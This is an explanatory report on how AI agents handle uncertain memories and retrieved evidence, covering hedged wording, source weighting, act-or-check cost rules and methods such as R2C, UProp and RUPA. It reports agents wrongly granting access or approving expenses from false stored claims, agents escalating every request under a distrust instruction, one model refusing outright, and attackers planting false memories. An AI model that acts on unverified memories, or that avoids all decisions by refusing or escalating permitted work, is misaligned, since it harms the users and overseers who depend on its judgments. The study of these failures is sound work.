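| Answer from the passage alone | a | e | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported by the passage | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
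| Correct, but from the model's own knowledge | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, but supported by the passage | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Wrong and unsupported | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The small model takes only the question and a passage as input, and is trained on pairs of passages for the same question. If passage *i* is more useful than passage *j*, the loss for their predicted scores υᵢ and υⱼ is max(0, *m* − (υᵢ − υⱼ)), which is zero once υᵢ exceeds υⱼ by at least the margin *m*. A second term trains the score to predict whether the answer was correct. Without this term, a passage that clearly states a wrong date would have almost half the maximum utility.

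The system uses the highest score among the retrieved passages as its confidence on a new question. In one example, the question was who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba. The first passage named Linda Davis, and the reader model answered correctly from it. The model gave wrong names from two other passages about Reba's duets. Those passages each scored about −3.9, or a 2% predicted chance of a correct answer.

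Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested the method on six question-answering datasets, with reader models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They report that it matched or outperformed methods that sample many answers, with the clearest advantage on complex questions, questions about rare subjects and questions with no answer. It also uses much less computation when the system is in use. But they trained a separate predictor for each reader model and dataset, using questions with known answers, so a developer would have to collect such questions for the agent's own memory.

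Taking the maximum also hides disagreement between passages. If the migration plan gives 1 June and the team calendar gives 8 June, both passages may look very useful, so the confidence stays high. The agent should compare the answers the best passages support before relying on the score.

### Repeating a search with changes

Some questions need several searches. To find out whether a deployment can go ahead on 2 June, an agent may look up the server's move, then the deployment's requirements, then the people who must approve it. An irrelevant result early on can send all the later searches in the wrong direction. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, measure confidence in the final answer by disturbing this process and checking whether the answer changes. Their method, R2C, has four steps:

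1. Run the system normally and record the reasoning and search query at each step.
2. Choose one of three changes at random. The system can paraphrase a search query, treat its findings so far as unhelpful and search again, or check whether the retrieved documents support the final answer. The first two changes apply at a randomly chosen step.
3. Continue from the changed step to a new answer.
4. Repeat ten times. The confidence is the share of new answers that match the original.

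If seven of the ten runs again conclude that the deployment can go ahead, the confidence is 0.7. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

The researchers tested five multi-step systems, all using Qwen-2.5-7B, on 500 questions from each of three datasets. The table gives the average AUROC, which here is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one.

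| Source of the confidence | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| R2C | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.77 |
| Cutting the original run at a random step and continuing | 0.77 |
| Starting again from the question each time | 0.74 |
| Four measures based on the probabilities of the model's words | 0.46 to 0.58 |

R2C did best in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and dataset. It probably works better because its runs retrieved more evidence, about 25 different documents per question, compared with 15 or 16 when the system started again or continued from a truncated run. The word probabilities were close to useless, so a developer should test them before using them to detect wrong answers in such systems.

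Soudani and colleagues also used the confidence to decide when the system should decline to answer. A decision counted as right if the system answered correctly or declined when its answer would have been wrong. With R2C, 80% of decisions were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the five systems answered only about 28% of the questions correctly, so a system that always declined would have been right about 72% of the time.

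Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be false. If every entry in the store about the move derives from the rumour about 1 June, R2C may give a confidence of 1. Grouping entries by source catches this error, which repeated searching misses. R2C is more useful when different searches could find independent evidence, as in a large document collection.

### How retrieval changes a model's uncertainty

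*URAG* compares how uncertain a model is with and without retrieval. Nguyen and colleagues turned eight datasets, on subjects from health claims to computer code, into multiple-choice questions. They used Gemini to write plausible wrong options where a dataset lacked suitable ones. They then used conformal prediction to form sets of options intended to contain the correct one 90% of the time. A smaller average set means the model's probabilities separate the correct option from the others more clearly.

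All the methods below except FiD used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The figures are averages over the eight datasets.

| Method | How it uses the documents | Accuracy | Options per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | – | 46% | 2.9 |
| Naive RAG | Searches once with the original question | 63% | 2.4 |
| Fusion | Searches with several rewordings and merges the rankings | 63% | 2.4 |
| HyDE | Writes a hypothetical answer and searches for similar text | 63% | 2.4 |
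| RAPTOR | Searches a tree of summaries | 62% | 2.4 |
| Self-RAG | Decides whether to search and rates the results | 61% | 2.5 |
| RAT | Revises its reasoning with new searches | 56% | 2.8 |
| REPLUG | Reads each passage separately and averages the probabilities | 62% | 3.4 |
| FiD | Encodes passages separately, with an older T5 model | 31% | 3.6 |

The simple methods did as well as any of the complicated ones, but no method was best everywhere. RAT was the most accurate on mathematics, at 46%, but did badly on a dataset of code changes. On health claims, Naive RAG raised accuracy from 45% to 54% but left the set size almost unchanged. REPLUG was as accurate as most of the others, but its sets were much larger. It averages the answers from separate passages, which preserves disagreement between them and may also dilute one good passage with several poor ones.

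To test the effect of irrelevant text, the researchers added ten random documents to the ten that each search had returned. For Naive RAG, the results were:

| Dataset | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Accuracy with irrelevant text added | Change in set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODEX (short coding tasks) | 88% | 86% | 85% | 1.69 to 1.64 |
| LCA (descriptions of code changes) | 21% | 76% | 22% | 2.46 to 4.47 |
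| DialFact (claims in conversations) | 47% | 72% | 47% | 2.05 to 2.36 |

Where retrieval had helped, the irrelevant documents erased the whole gain. The sets also grew, so the model's probabilities reflected some of the damage. On ODEX, the model could already answer most of the questions, and the extra text made little difference. Retrieving more documents had mixed effects. When Fusion used 500 documents instead of 10, its accuracy fell from 82% to 68% on LCA but rose from 66% to 68% on general questions.

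Nguyen and colleagues conclude that retrieval can amplify confident errors, but set sizes alone can't show this. If a model becomes overconfident on every question, a threshold fitted to its past answers shifts to compensate, and the sets may not change. A direct test would record the model's stated confidence with and without the irrelevant text, then compare both with its accuracy.

The researchers did show that models respond to stated confidence. Naive RAG got 39% of the mathematics questions right when the prompt contained the model's own probabilities for each option, but 29% when they swapped the highest probability with a lower one and kept the documents the same. A wrong confidence number in a memory entry could similarly mislead a reader model.

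### When the evidence is sufficient

Retrieved evidence is sufficient for a question if a careful reader could answer from it without guessing. This depends on the question, so an entry can be enough for one purpose and too little for another:

| Question | Evidence that would be sufficient |
|---|---|
| What date did the developer mention? | The message of 12 May |
| What is the planned date now? | The operations team's current plan |
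| Can the deployment go ahead on 2 June? | The current plan, the deployment's requirements and any approvals |

Relevant but insufficient evidence can be worse than none, because a model may answer from it instead of declining, as some models did in Kwon's tests with planted errors. A single accuracy figure can hide this failure. Three of the datasets in *URAG* include "Not enough information" among the options, but their accuracy figures combine it with the others, so a model that never chose it could still get a respectable score.

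The final check in R2C can serve as a simple test of sufficiency. The model summarises the evidence it retrieved, then judges whether this supports the answer and whether the answer fully addresses the question. For important actions, the developer can make the test stricter by listing the required facts in advance. Before a booking, the software could require a date, a named source, the time of the last confirmation and the name of the server. It would reject "The test server moves on 1 June" because it names no source, however similar the sentence is to the question. The list catches missing facts, but the agent still has to judge whether the source is good enough.

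### Checking retrieval alone

A developer can test the search without running the reader model. Khan and Lipizzi found that in all 40 runs with notes, the final reply contained exactly the requirements that the search had returned, so for simple recall of this kind, a developer can explain the score from the search log alone.

A useful test has about 100 questions: 60 with a current answer in the store, 20 with only an outdated or withdrawn entry, and 20 about subjects nobody has mentioned. For each question with a relevant entry, the developer records that entry's identifier and checks whether the search returns it. If the search finds 42 of the 60 current answers, its recall is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%.

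The developer then looks up the other 18 directly, by identifier or attribute name. If an entry appears, the original search missed it. If it doesn't, the fault lies in extraction, consolidation or storage, and better search won't help.

The search will still return the nearest entries for the 20 subjects that nobody has mentioned. The highest scores for these subjects should be clearly below those for the 60 questions with answers. If the two ranges overlap, a score threshold can't reliably separate missing information from a poor match, and the store needs a list of attribute names.

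The 20 outdated or withdrawn entries deserve a separate count, because a search can return a usable-looking fact and miss the entry that cancels it. Mullick and Tüzün had 104 questions for which the store held an entry that should have warned the agent. They compared several ways of retrieving it:

| Retrieval method | Average entries returned | Warning entries found |
|---|---|---|
| Five most similar entries | 5.00 | 52% |
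| More of the most similar entries | 5.43 | 54% |
| Newest entry for each attribute | 5.43 | 23% |
| Five most similar, plus outdated or withdrawn entries with a matching attribute name | 5.46 | 82% |

Keeping only the newest entry for each attribute missed all 26 retracted plans. Looking up entries by name added, on average, less than half an entry per question and needed no language model, so it is worth trying before a larger search or a better embedding model.

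Finally, the developer should repeat the test after adding five rewordings of one note, and again after adding ten unrelated notes for every relevant one. If recall drops with the rewordings, the search needs to group them. If it drops with the unrelated notes, the developer can try other embedding models or restrict the search by attribute.

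## Deciding on the strength of a retrieved memory

Suppose the earlier steps have preserved both signs of doubt, and on 28 May the search returns "Someone said the test server probably moves on 1 June". Keeping those signs is useful only if the reader model treats this sentence differently from "The test server moves on 1 June". In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon tested whether it does by putting memories directly into the prompt, so that no store or search could change them.

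### The same false claim in different wordings

An access-control agent received one sentence about Alice's clearance and a series of requests. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, were viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice was a viewer, but every version of the sentence gave her level as admin. The agent could grant each request, deny it or escalate it (pass the decision to someone else). The table shows the share of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted.

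| Wording of the memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Plain fact that "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Something "a user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

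81% is the highest figure possible with this mix of requests. With the plain wording, all five models granted every request that is allowed for an admin but not for a viewer. Naming a user as the source made a real difference only for Haiku.

"Probably" stopped all wrong grants by the two Anthropic models but only some by the other three. The other three may have been partly justified, since "probably" is a fairly strong claim. In Kwon's second test, GPT-4o mini and Qwen each had an average wrong-grant rate of 13% across "probably", "may" and "might". If the rate for "probably" was again 40%, the rates for "may" and "might" were close to zero.

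Hearsay wording did the least to prevent wrong grants. "Alice is reportedly an admin" had the same effect as the plain fact on four models, and Llama still granted 68% of requests. Kwon also tried nine hearsay expressions on three models, with 20 requests each. With "Someone said", the developer's own phrase, the models wrongly granted 35% to 45% of requests, compared with 85% for the plain fact. With "I heard", Sonnet wrongly granted none and Llama 85%. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests on hearsay, but GPT-5.4 mini granted 41% and Qwen3-235B 44%.

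Kwon then searched the models' explanations for mentions of the doubt expressed by "reportedly". GPT-4o mini and Llama mentioned it in 0 of 19 grants. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19, often pointing out that nobody had verified the clearance, but granted access anyway. An explanation may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but the models seem to fail in two different ways. A clearer rule about when to act might help Sonnet, but it would do little for a model that overlooks the word.

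A hedge that works in one task may fail in another. Kwon repeated the test with an agent that approves expenses using a remembered budget that was too high. The ceiling in this test was 38%. When the memory gave the budget as "probably around" the false figure, Sonnet wrongly approved 33%, though "probably" had stopped it completely in access control. The phrase may suggest rounding rather than doubt, or access control may sound more dangerous. Only the statement that nobody had reconciled the figure worked on all five models.

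To test whether a bias toward approval explained these results, Kwon made Alice an admin and had the memory call her a viewer. When the memory stated this as plain fact, Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama wrongly refused her every time. When it said "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama escalated instead, while GPT-4o mini still refused. So the agents follow the claim whether it favors approval or refusal. A false entry saying that the server move has been cancelled would stop an agent from preparing for it, just as a false date makes it book the wrong day.

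### What "probably" means to a model

Models interpret probability words roughly as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven such words into numbers from 0 to 100. The models put the words in the same order as people do, but mostly gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people.

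No single number is correct for "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, and that they read probability words as higher when the event is common or its consequences are severe. It is therefore unlikely that the wrong grants in Kwon's tests happen because models don't know what the words mean. A model can give a reasonable number for "probably" when asked and still not use that number when it decides.

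Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate call, turn the word back into a number. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

If a store already holds a measured probability, translating it into a word for the reader model can only add error. An error of five points would not change the decision about the test server, since 0.51 is far below the 0.8 needed to book, but it could change the decision about a claim at 0.78.

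Words that a model writes about its own answers need a separate scale. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) compares the hedges that two models wrote with how often the answers were right:

| Model wrote | Qwen, share right | Llama, share right |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or similar | 80% | 71% |
| "Likely" or similar | 42% | 51% |
| "Not sure" or similar | 28% | 30% |
| No hedge | 59% | 61% |

The order is right, but the answers Qwen marked "likely" were wrong more than half the time. A later reader that took the word in its usual sense would be much too confident. Qwen did not hedge in 67% of its answers.

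Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fit a number to each uncertainty word using a model's own record of right and wrong answers. If every answer contains one such word, the best-fitting value for a word is the share of answers containing it that were right. For answers with several words, the method averages their values, and it estimates the values of rare words partly from words of similar meaning. The method suits an agent's own notes, because developers can check some of them to build the table of values. Since the table is based on the model's own use of each word, it can't be used to interpret the colleague's "probably".

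### How much weight the source gets

Kwon concludes that models respond to confident phrasing and not to the source. This conclusion is too general, since "a user states" gives little information about whether the user can be trusted. Other experiments find that models do respond to sources, though often too strongly or too weakly.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a situation, a hypothesis about it and one new piece of information. For example, the ground is wet, the hypothesis is that it rained, and the new information is that there is a water-splashing festival nearby, which should make rain less likely. The prompt introduced the information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the first wording, the models' stated probability moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. With the second, it moved 2 to 9 points less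 in 13 of 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Current models discount hearsay a little. Jhang had no correct answers to compare the size of the change against, and the right discount depends on who the "someone" behind the report is. But in seven set-ups, hearsay also moved the probability in the wrong direction more often. This is a fault whatever the right discount is, because a weak report should still move a belief in the right direction, only by less.

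Stated track records have an effect too. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed the same false claim more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how strong this effect is on multiple-choice questions with four options. Suppose a source names the right option with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. By Bayes' rule, its suggestion should multiply the odds of the option it names by

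3r/(1 − r)

This gives 1 at *r* = 0.25, because a source that does no better than chance adds no information. It gives 0.16 at a stated accuracy of 5% and 57 at 95%, so the suggestion should count about 360 times as much at the higher accuracy. It counted about 4.3 times as much on Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 times as much on Gemma 4 E2B.

Both models even moved towards the answers of a source described as always wrong. In the main test, attributing the suggestion to the user's dog raised the odds of the suggested option at least sevenfold. But when told that a professor thought an option was *not* the answer, both models moved away from it. They evidently responded better to a plain statement that an option was wrong than to a number that implied it.

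Both models are very small, and larger ones can do much better, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did in the tests by Shao and colleagues. However, the models in those tests had to give a probability, whereas those in Kwon's had to choose an action.

A better model also can't use a source that the memory system has lost. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) reports a test in which two models answered from the same stored memories. With A-MEM's entries, Gemini scored 88% and Qwen3-32B scored 73%. With Mem0's entries, both scored 41.5%.

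### Tags, distrust and second sources

Kwon compared three ways of making the access agent more careful, including a tag marking the claim as unverified and an instruction that the memory was unreliable and that the agent must escalate if its decision depended on it. The table shows how often each model wrongly granted requests when the memory was false and needlessly escalated them when it was true. Without a tag or instruction, the models wrongly granted 77% and needlessly escalated none.

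| Model | Wrong grants with tag | Needless escalations with tag | Wrong grants with instruction | Needless escalations with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The tag had no effect on wrong grants by GPT-4o mini and Qwen. The models that did respond to it also escalated many correct cases. Kwon put the same tag on true and false memories, so no model could use it to avoid wrong grants without also escalating correct cases. A tag can help an agent tell true claims from false ones only if it appears more often on the false ones.

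Small changes in wording also mattered. In the budget task, GPT-4o mini's error rate was 66% with or without a bracketed tag marking the figure as unreconciled. In the wording test, its error rate fell to zero when the budget was described as recorded but "never reconciled". Kwon's explanation is that a model can ignore a label beside a confident claim more easily than doubt within the claim. This is plausible, but the two tests did not isolate the effect of the words' position.

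With the distrust instruction, agents made no wrong grants here, and in the budget task only Llama made wrong approvals, at 6%. But every decision depended on the memory, so an agent that followed the instruction had to escalate every request, and it avoided errors only by making no decisions that could be wrong. Escalating everything is not calibration, because it treats a confirmed date and a rumour alike and does not require the agent's confidence to match how often its claims are true.

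An agent can also lose by never deciding for itself. In the earlier example of a store that mixes confirmed dates with rumours, always asking led to a loss of 1 unit per decision, compared with 0.625 for asking only about the rumours. Any test of a safeguard should therefore include correct memories and report how many of them the agent still acts on.

Qwen's results do suggest a use for instructions, since the model completely ignored the tag but always followed the instruction. A selective instruction, such as "If the source is unnamed, ask operations before booking", would tell the model what to do with doubtful entries and leave it free to act on the others. Kwon did not test this version.

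With the third remedy, the staff directory, three models decided every request correctly despite the false memory. They also granted legitimate requests when memory and directory agreed. They did equally well when the memory was stated as plain fact, so the improvement came from the directory rather than from any warning about the memory. But the directory was designed to be correct, and the models were told in the prompt that it was authoritative. If one entry in ten were out of date, an agent that always followed the directory would be wrong about one person in ten.

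A second source must also be more than the first one repeated. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and organisations. Most preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repetition could reverse this preference:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it, in points |
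|---|---|
| Twice, from two different users | 34 |
| Twice, from the same user | 30 |
| Once, with two users named | 6 |

The models responded mainly to the repeated text, not to the number of people who made the claim. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original preference. Grouping the entries so that the model sees each claim once avoids the problem, but the model may then give too little weight to real agreement.

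None of these remedies fully defends against an attacker who inserts false memories, because the attacker can make those memories look certain and well sourced.

### When to act and when to check

The earlier threshold of 0.8 for booking the deployment is one case of a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that a remembered claim is true, *W* the cost of acting on it if it is false, and *K* the cost of checking. Acting at once costs (1 − p)W on average. If a check always gives the right answer, it costs just *K*. The agent should therefore act without checking only if (1 − p)W is less than *K*, which is the same as

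p > 1 − K/W

The calculation from source, extraction, age and match gave *p* = 0.51 for the move on 1 June. With invented costs, the agent should treat this one claim differently depending on what it wants to do:

| Use of the date | W | K | Probability needed | Average cost of acting at 0.51 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil it into a draft plan | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.74 | Act |
| Book the deployment | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.45 | Ask operations |
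| Shut down the old server | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 49 | Ask operations |

The rule also shows when a lost hedge does damage. A reader that takes the flat sentence as 95% certain and one that uses 0.51 choose differently only if a mistake is about 2 to 20 times as bad as having to check. Below that range both readers act, and above it both check. So for the most dangerous actions, a developer can have the agent always check, without needing a good probability.

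Real checks can be wrong. If the agent follows a second source that is right with probability *r*, checking costs K + (1 − r)W on average, and it is worthwhile when

r − p > K/W

For the booking, K/W is 0.2, so the second source must be right more than 71% of the time to be worth consulting. Checking an operations calendar that is right 95% of the time lowers the average loss to 1.25. Asking a colleague who is right 60% of the time gives an average loss of 3, which is worse than booking at once.

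The agent may also be able to do nothing, and the wrong refusals in Kwon's mirrored test show why this option needs its own loss. Suppose leaving the deployment unbooked loses 3 units if the date was right. With a 0.51 probability that the date is right, the expected loss is 1.53 units. Asking operations is still best, but if nobody answers, leaving the deployment unbooked is better than booking it.

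If several bookings depend on the same date, the agent should add up the costs of getting all of them wrong, because one message to operations settles the date for every booking.

### Giving the agent a way to ask

A rule that tells an agent to ask is useless if the agent has no way to ask. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon tested agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by calling tools. The agents' memories held a wrong conclusion without the evidence behind it. When an escalation tool was available, frontier models took the wrong action in at most 7% of cases, while open-weight models and GPT-4o mini took it in 78% to 96%. Without the tool, three of the four frontier models took the wrong action, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused.

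The tool is therefore necessary, but weaker models may not use it, so it is safer for software to apply the rule. The developer sets *W* and *K* for each tool, and the software takes *p* from the measured record for that kind of source and entry, not from the reader model's estimate based on the wording. Where there is no such record, the developer can list the actions that always need a check.

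## Tracking confidence over many steps

The rule for when to act and when to check covers one claim at a time. Over a long task, an agent's conclusions become inputs to its next steps, and some become memories for later tasks. A wrong conclusion can then change what evidence the agent sees, and may prevent it from seeing the evidence that would correct the mistake.

### A tool that never gets another chance

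In the earlier example, one timeout raised the probability that a tool was broken from 0.10 to 0.69. Suppose a company's agents use 1,000 tools with the same error rates. Of the 100 broken tools, 99 time out on the first call, and so do 45 of the 900 working ones. If the agents write "broken" after a timeout and avoid the tool from then on, they lose 45 working tools for good, because they never make the calls that would show those entries are wrong. They also mistake one broken tool for a working one, but they can correct that entry when they call the tool again and it fails.

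An agent that avoids a tool it believes is broken may also fill its memory with copies of that claim by writing "used the backup search because the main one is broken" after every task.

Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, describes how a confident wrong action can also produce a misleading result that makes the agent look more certain at the next step. For example, an agent that queries the staging server by mistake gets a clear answer about the wrong machine. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, call this self-reinforcing error a "spiral of hallucination". Once the agent's guess is in its history, the agent treats it as part of the situation in later steps.

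### When a retest is worth its cost

A deliberate retest breaks the loop. Let *p* be the probability that the tool works, *K* the cost of a trial call, *G* the saving per task from using the tool instead of the backup, and *n* the number of later tasks that could use it. Ignoring the few misleading results, a retest is worthwhile when

p × n × G > K

Suppose a trial call takes one minute and a working tool saves half a minute per task:

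| When the agent considers a retest | Probability that the tool works | Later tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| After one timeout | 0.31 | 7 |
| Straight after a second timeout | 0.02 | 90 |
| Two weeks after the second timeout | 0.76 | 3 |

The last row assumes that engineers repair half of the broken tools each week and that no working tool breaks. With these numbers, an agent should retest soon after a single timeout if it expects to need the tool often, but should usually wait after two. It can approximate this timing by writing a retest date beside the word "broken" and doubling the wait after each failure. The retest must be harmless. An agent can safely repeat a search, but repeating a payment that timed out could send the money twice, because the first attempt may have gone through.

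### Four steps and their average

Suppose the agent has to book a deployment for the first day after the test server's move. It goes through four steps, with these invented confidences:

| Step | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the request and plan the work | 0.98 |
| 2. Retrieve the date of the move from memory | 0.51 |
| 3. Work out the first day after that date | 0.97 |
| 4. Book the deployment for 2 June | 0.98 |

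The average is 0.86, above the 0.8 needed for booking. But the booking is right only if every step is right. If each confidence is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones were, the probability that all four are right is 0.98 × 0.51 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.48. Averaging offsets the one low confidence with the three high ones, and the problem gets worse with more high-confidence steps. Another 16 steps at 0.98 would raise the average to 0.96.

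The lowest confidence, 0.51, reveals the problem here, but the minimum can also raise false alarms. If step 2 had been a side search that the booking didn't depend on, the probability of a correct booking would be 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93, yet the average and the minimum would be unchanged. A good method therefore has to find the weak step and determine whether the answer depends on it.

### SAUP: weighting steps by the agent's situation

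Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step a weight that depends on how the task seems to be going. A conference published the work in 2025 as *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). SAUP needs two kinds of input for each step *i*. The step's uncertainty Uᵢ comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its thought and action. Its weight Wᵢ comes from two text distances, one between the question and the agent's work so far, and one between the action and its result. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of observations, uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off. The uncertainty of a run with *N* steps is

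U = √( (1/N) × Σ (WᵢUᵢ)² )

Squaring makes one very uncertain step count for more than several slightly uncertain ones.

The researchers tested SAUP with GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, which could search the web or Wikipedia. HotpotQA has questions that combine several facts, MMLU has exam questions, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps. These are average AUROCs over the three models:

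| Method | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of a single step | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Average over all steps | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| SAUP formula with equal weights | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| SAUP | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain on StrategyQA comes from the weights, but they don't always help. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, a plain average scored 0.781 and SAUP 0.778. The hidden Markov model also needs hand-labelled runs. A simpler version that uses the distances directly needs no labels, and on StrategyQA with the larger Llama model it scored 0.81, against 0.78 for the trained version.

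### UProp: separating a step's own uncertainty from what it inherits

An agent can make a decision without hesitation and still be wrong because of an earlier choice. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the two sources of doubt. Let Yₜ be the decision at step *t*. Its entropy H(Yₜ), a measure of how much the decision varies if the agent starts the task again, splits into two parts:

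H(Yₜ) = H(Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁) + I(Yₜ; Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁)

A step's total uncertainty is the sum of its own uncertainty once the earlier decisions are fixed and the uncertainty it inherits from them, which is called mutual information. Suppose an agent must first decide whether "the server" means the test server or the staging server, and in repeated runs it chooses each half the time. It then reports the chosen server's date with complete certainty, and the two servers have different dates. The second step has 0 bits of uncertainty of its own and inherits 1 bit, so a method that measures uncertainty only within that step will miss the inherited bit.

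Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every possible sequence of decisions. UProp instead runs the task ten times and samples ten decisions at each step. It continues with one of them and measures how much the other nine differ from it in wording. The more they differ, the more uncertainty later steps inherit. A four-step task therefore needs about 400 sampled decisions, even more than R2C's ten reruns.

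On the operating-system tasks of AgentBench, where an agent works in Linux, UProp averaged an AUROC of 0.77 across five models, and the best single-step method averaged 0.75. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. Removing the inherited part lowered the AgentBench score by 4 to 7 points, depending on the model. Duan and colleagues did not compare UProp with SAUP.

In the UProp experiments, inherited uncertainty also made up most of the total after the first few steps. This is weak evidence about how agents behave, because UProp adds a term for every earlier decision, so the inherited share tends to grow by construction. A more serious weakness is that UProp's approximation of mutual information uses the spread of earlier decisions but does not account for whether the later step used them. If an earlier decision belonged to a side search that had no effect on the later step, the true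 mutual information would be zero, but the approximation would still count the spread of that decision.

### RUPA: following links between steps

RUPA, which Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Sequence to Structure*, tries to identify the earlier steps that matter. It draws a graph with a node for each user message, model step and tool result. A model step's own uncertainty comes from its word probabilities. A tool result's comes from visible signs of trouble, such as an error, an empty response or a conflict with other results. Software then links each step to earlier ones, using text similarity and matching tool calls. Each type of link has a fixed strength:

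| Link to an earlier step | Strength |
|---|---|
| Repeats its reasoning or tool call | 0.95 |
| Responds to feedback about a failure | 0.85 |
| Follows the latest result or instruction | 0.75 |
| Builds on its partial solution | 0.65 |
| Tries an alternative to it | 0.45 |
| Comes directly after it | 0.35 |

RUPA multiplies the strength by an estimate of how informative that type of link is, and by 0.8 for each additional step of distance. With *w* for the resulting weights and Rᵢ for the uncertainty of an earlier step, the uncertainty of step *t* is

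Rₜ = Uₜ + 0.7 × (Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ) + 0.3 × mₜ

Here Uₜ is the step's own uncertainty and mₜ is an average over all earlier steps, weighted toward recent ones. An extra term raises the uncertainty when a step drifts away from the original task. By default, RUPA links a step only to others within a five-step window. Uncertainty from further back can still reach it through the steps in between.

Ma and colleagues tested six open-weight models on τ-2 (customer service), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and GAIA (general research questions). Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the AUROCs were:

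| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's words | 0.64 |
| UProp | 0.66 |
| SAUP | 0.67 |
| Tracer, which combines warning signs across the run | 0.67 |
| RUPA | 0.71 |

RUPA had the highest average for every model but did not lead on every benchmark. On τ-2, UProp scored 0.72 with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 0.58 for RUPA, and was also slightly ahead with Gemma 4 31B.

A test with one model, MiniMax-M2.7, suggests that the links matter. The full method scored 0.718, compared with 0.678 without the graph and 0.681 with random links. RUPA is also useful for failures in which the model seemed confident. Among the GAIA runs with the lowest word entropy, RUPA scored about 0.85, while the other probability-based measures were no better than guessing.

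Besides grading an agent, the RUPA score can help it choose actions. When Qwen3.5-27B sampled several actions at each step and took the one with the lowest score, it completed 21.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Choosing at random gave 10.5%, and choosing by word entropy gave 14.1%.

### Keeping confidence and its reasons in memory

SAUP, UProp and RUPA produce a score that other software has to act on. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, published in January 2026, describes a dual-process framework that lets the agent respond to its own uncertainty. At every step of the fast process, the model outputs an action, a confidence between 0 and 1 and the reason for any uncertainty. All three stay in the agent's working memory with the action's result, so they are part of the model's input when it chooses the next action.

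The slow process starts when the stated confidence is below a threshold, which worked best at about 0.9. The model reconsiders the step three times, with an instruction to address the doubt it gave. Each proposed action then gets the score

S(a) = (1/3) × (sum of the confidences of the attempts that chose *a*)

If two attempts propose asking operations, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and a third proposes booking at 0.95, asking scores (0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 0.57 and booking scores 0.95/3 = 0.32. The agent normally sees only its recent steps, but if the best score is still below the threshold, it loads the full history and reconsiders again. Two of three attempts that agree with complete confidence score only 0.67, so any disagreement makes the agent load the full history.

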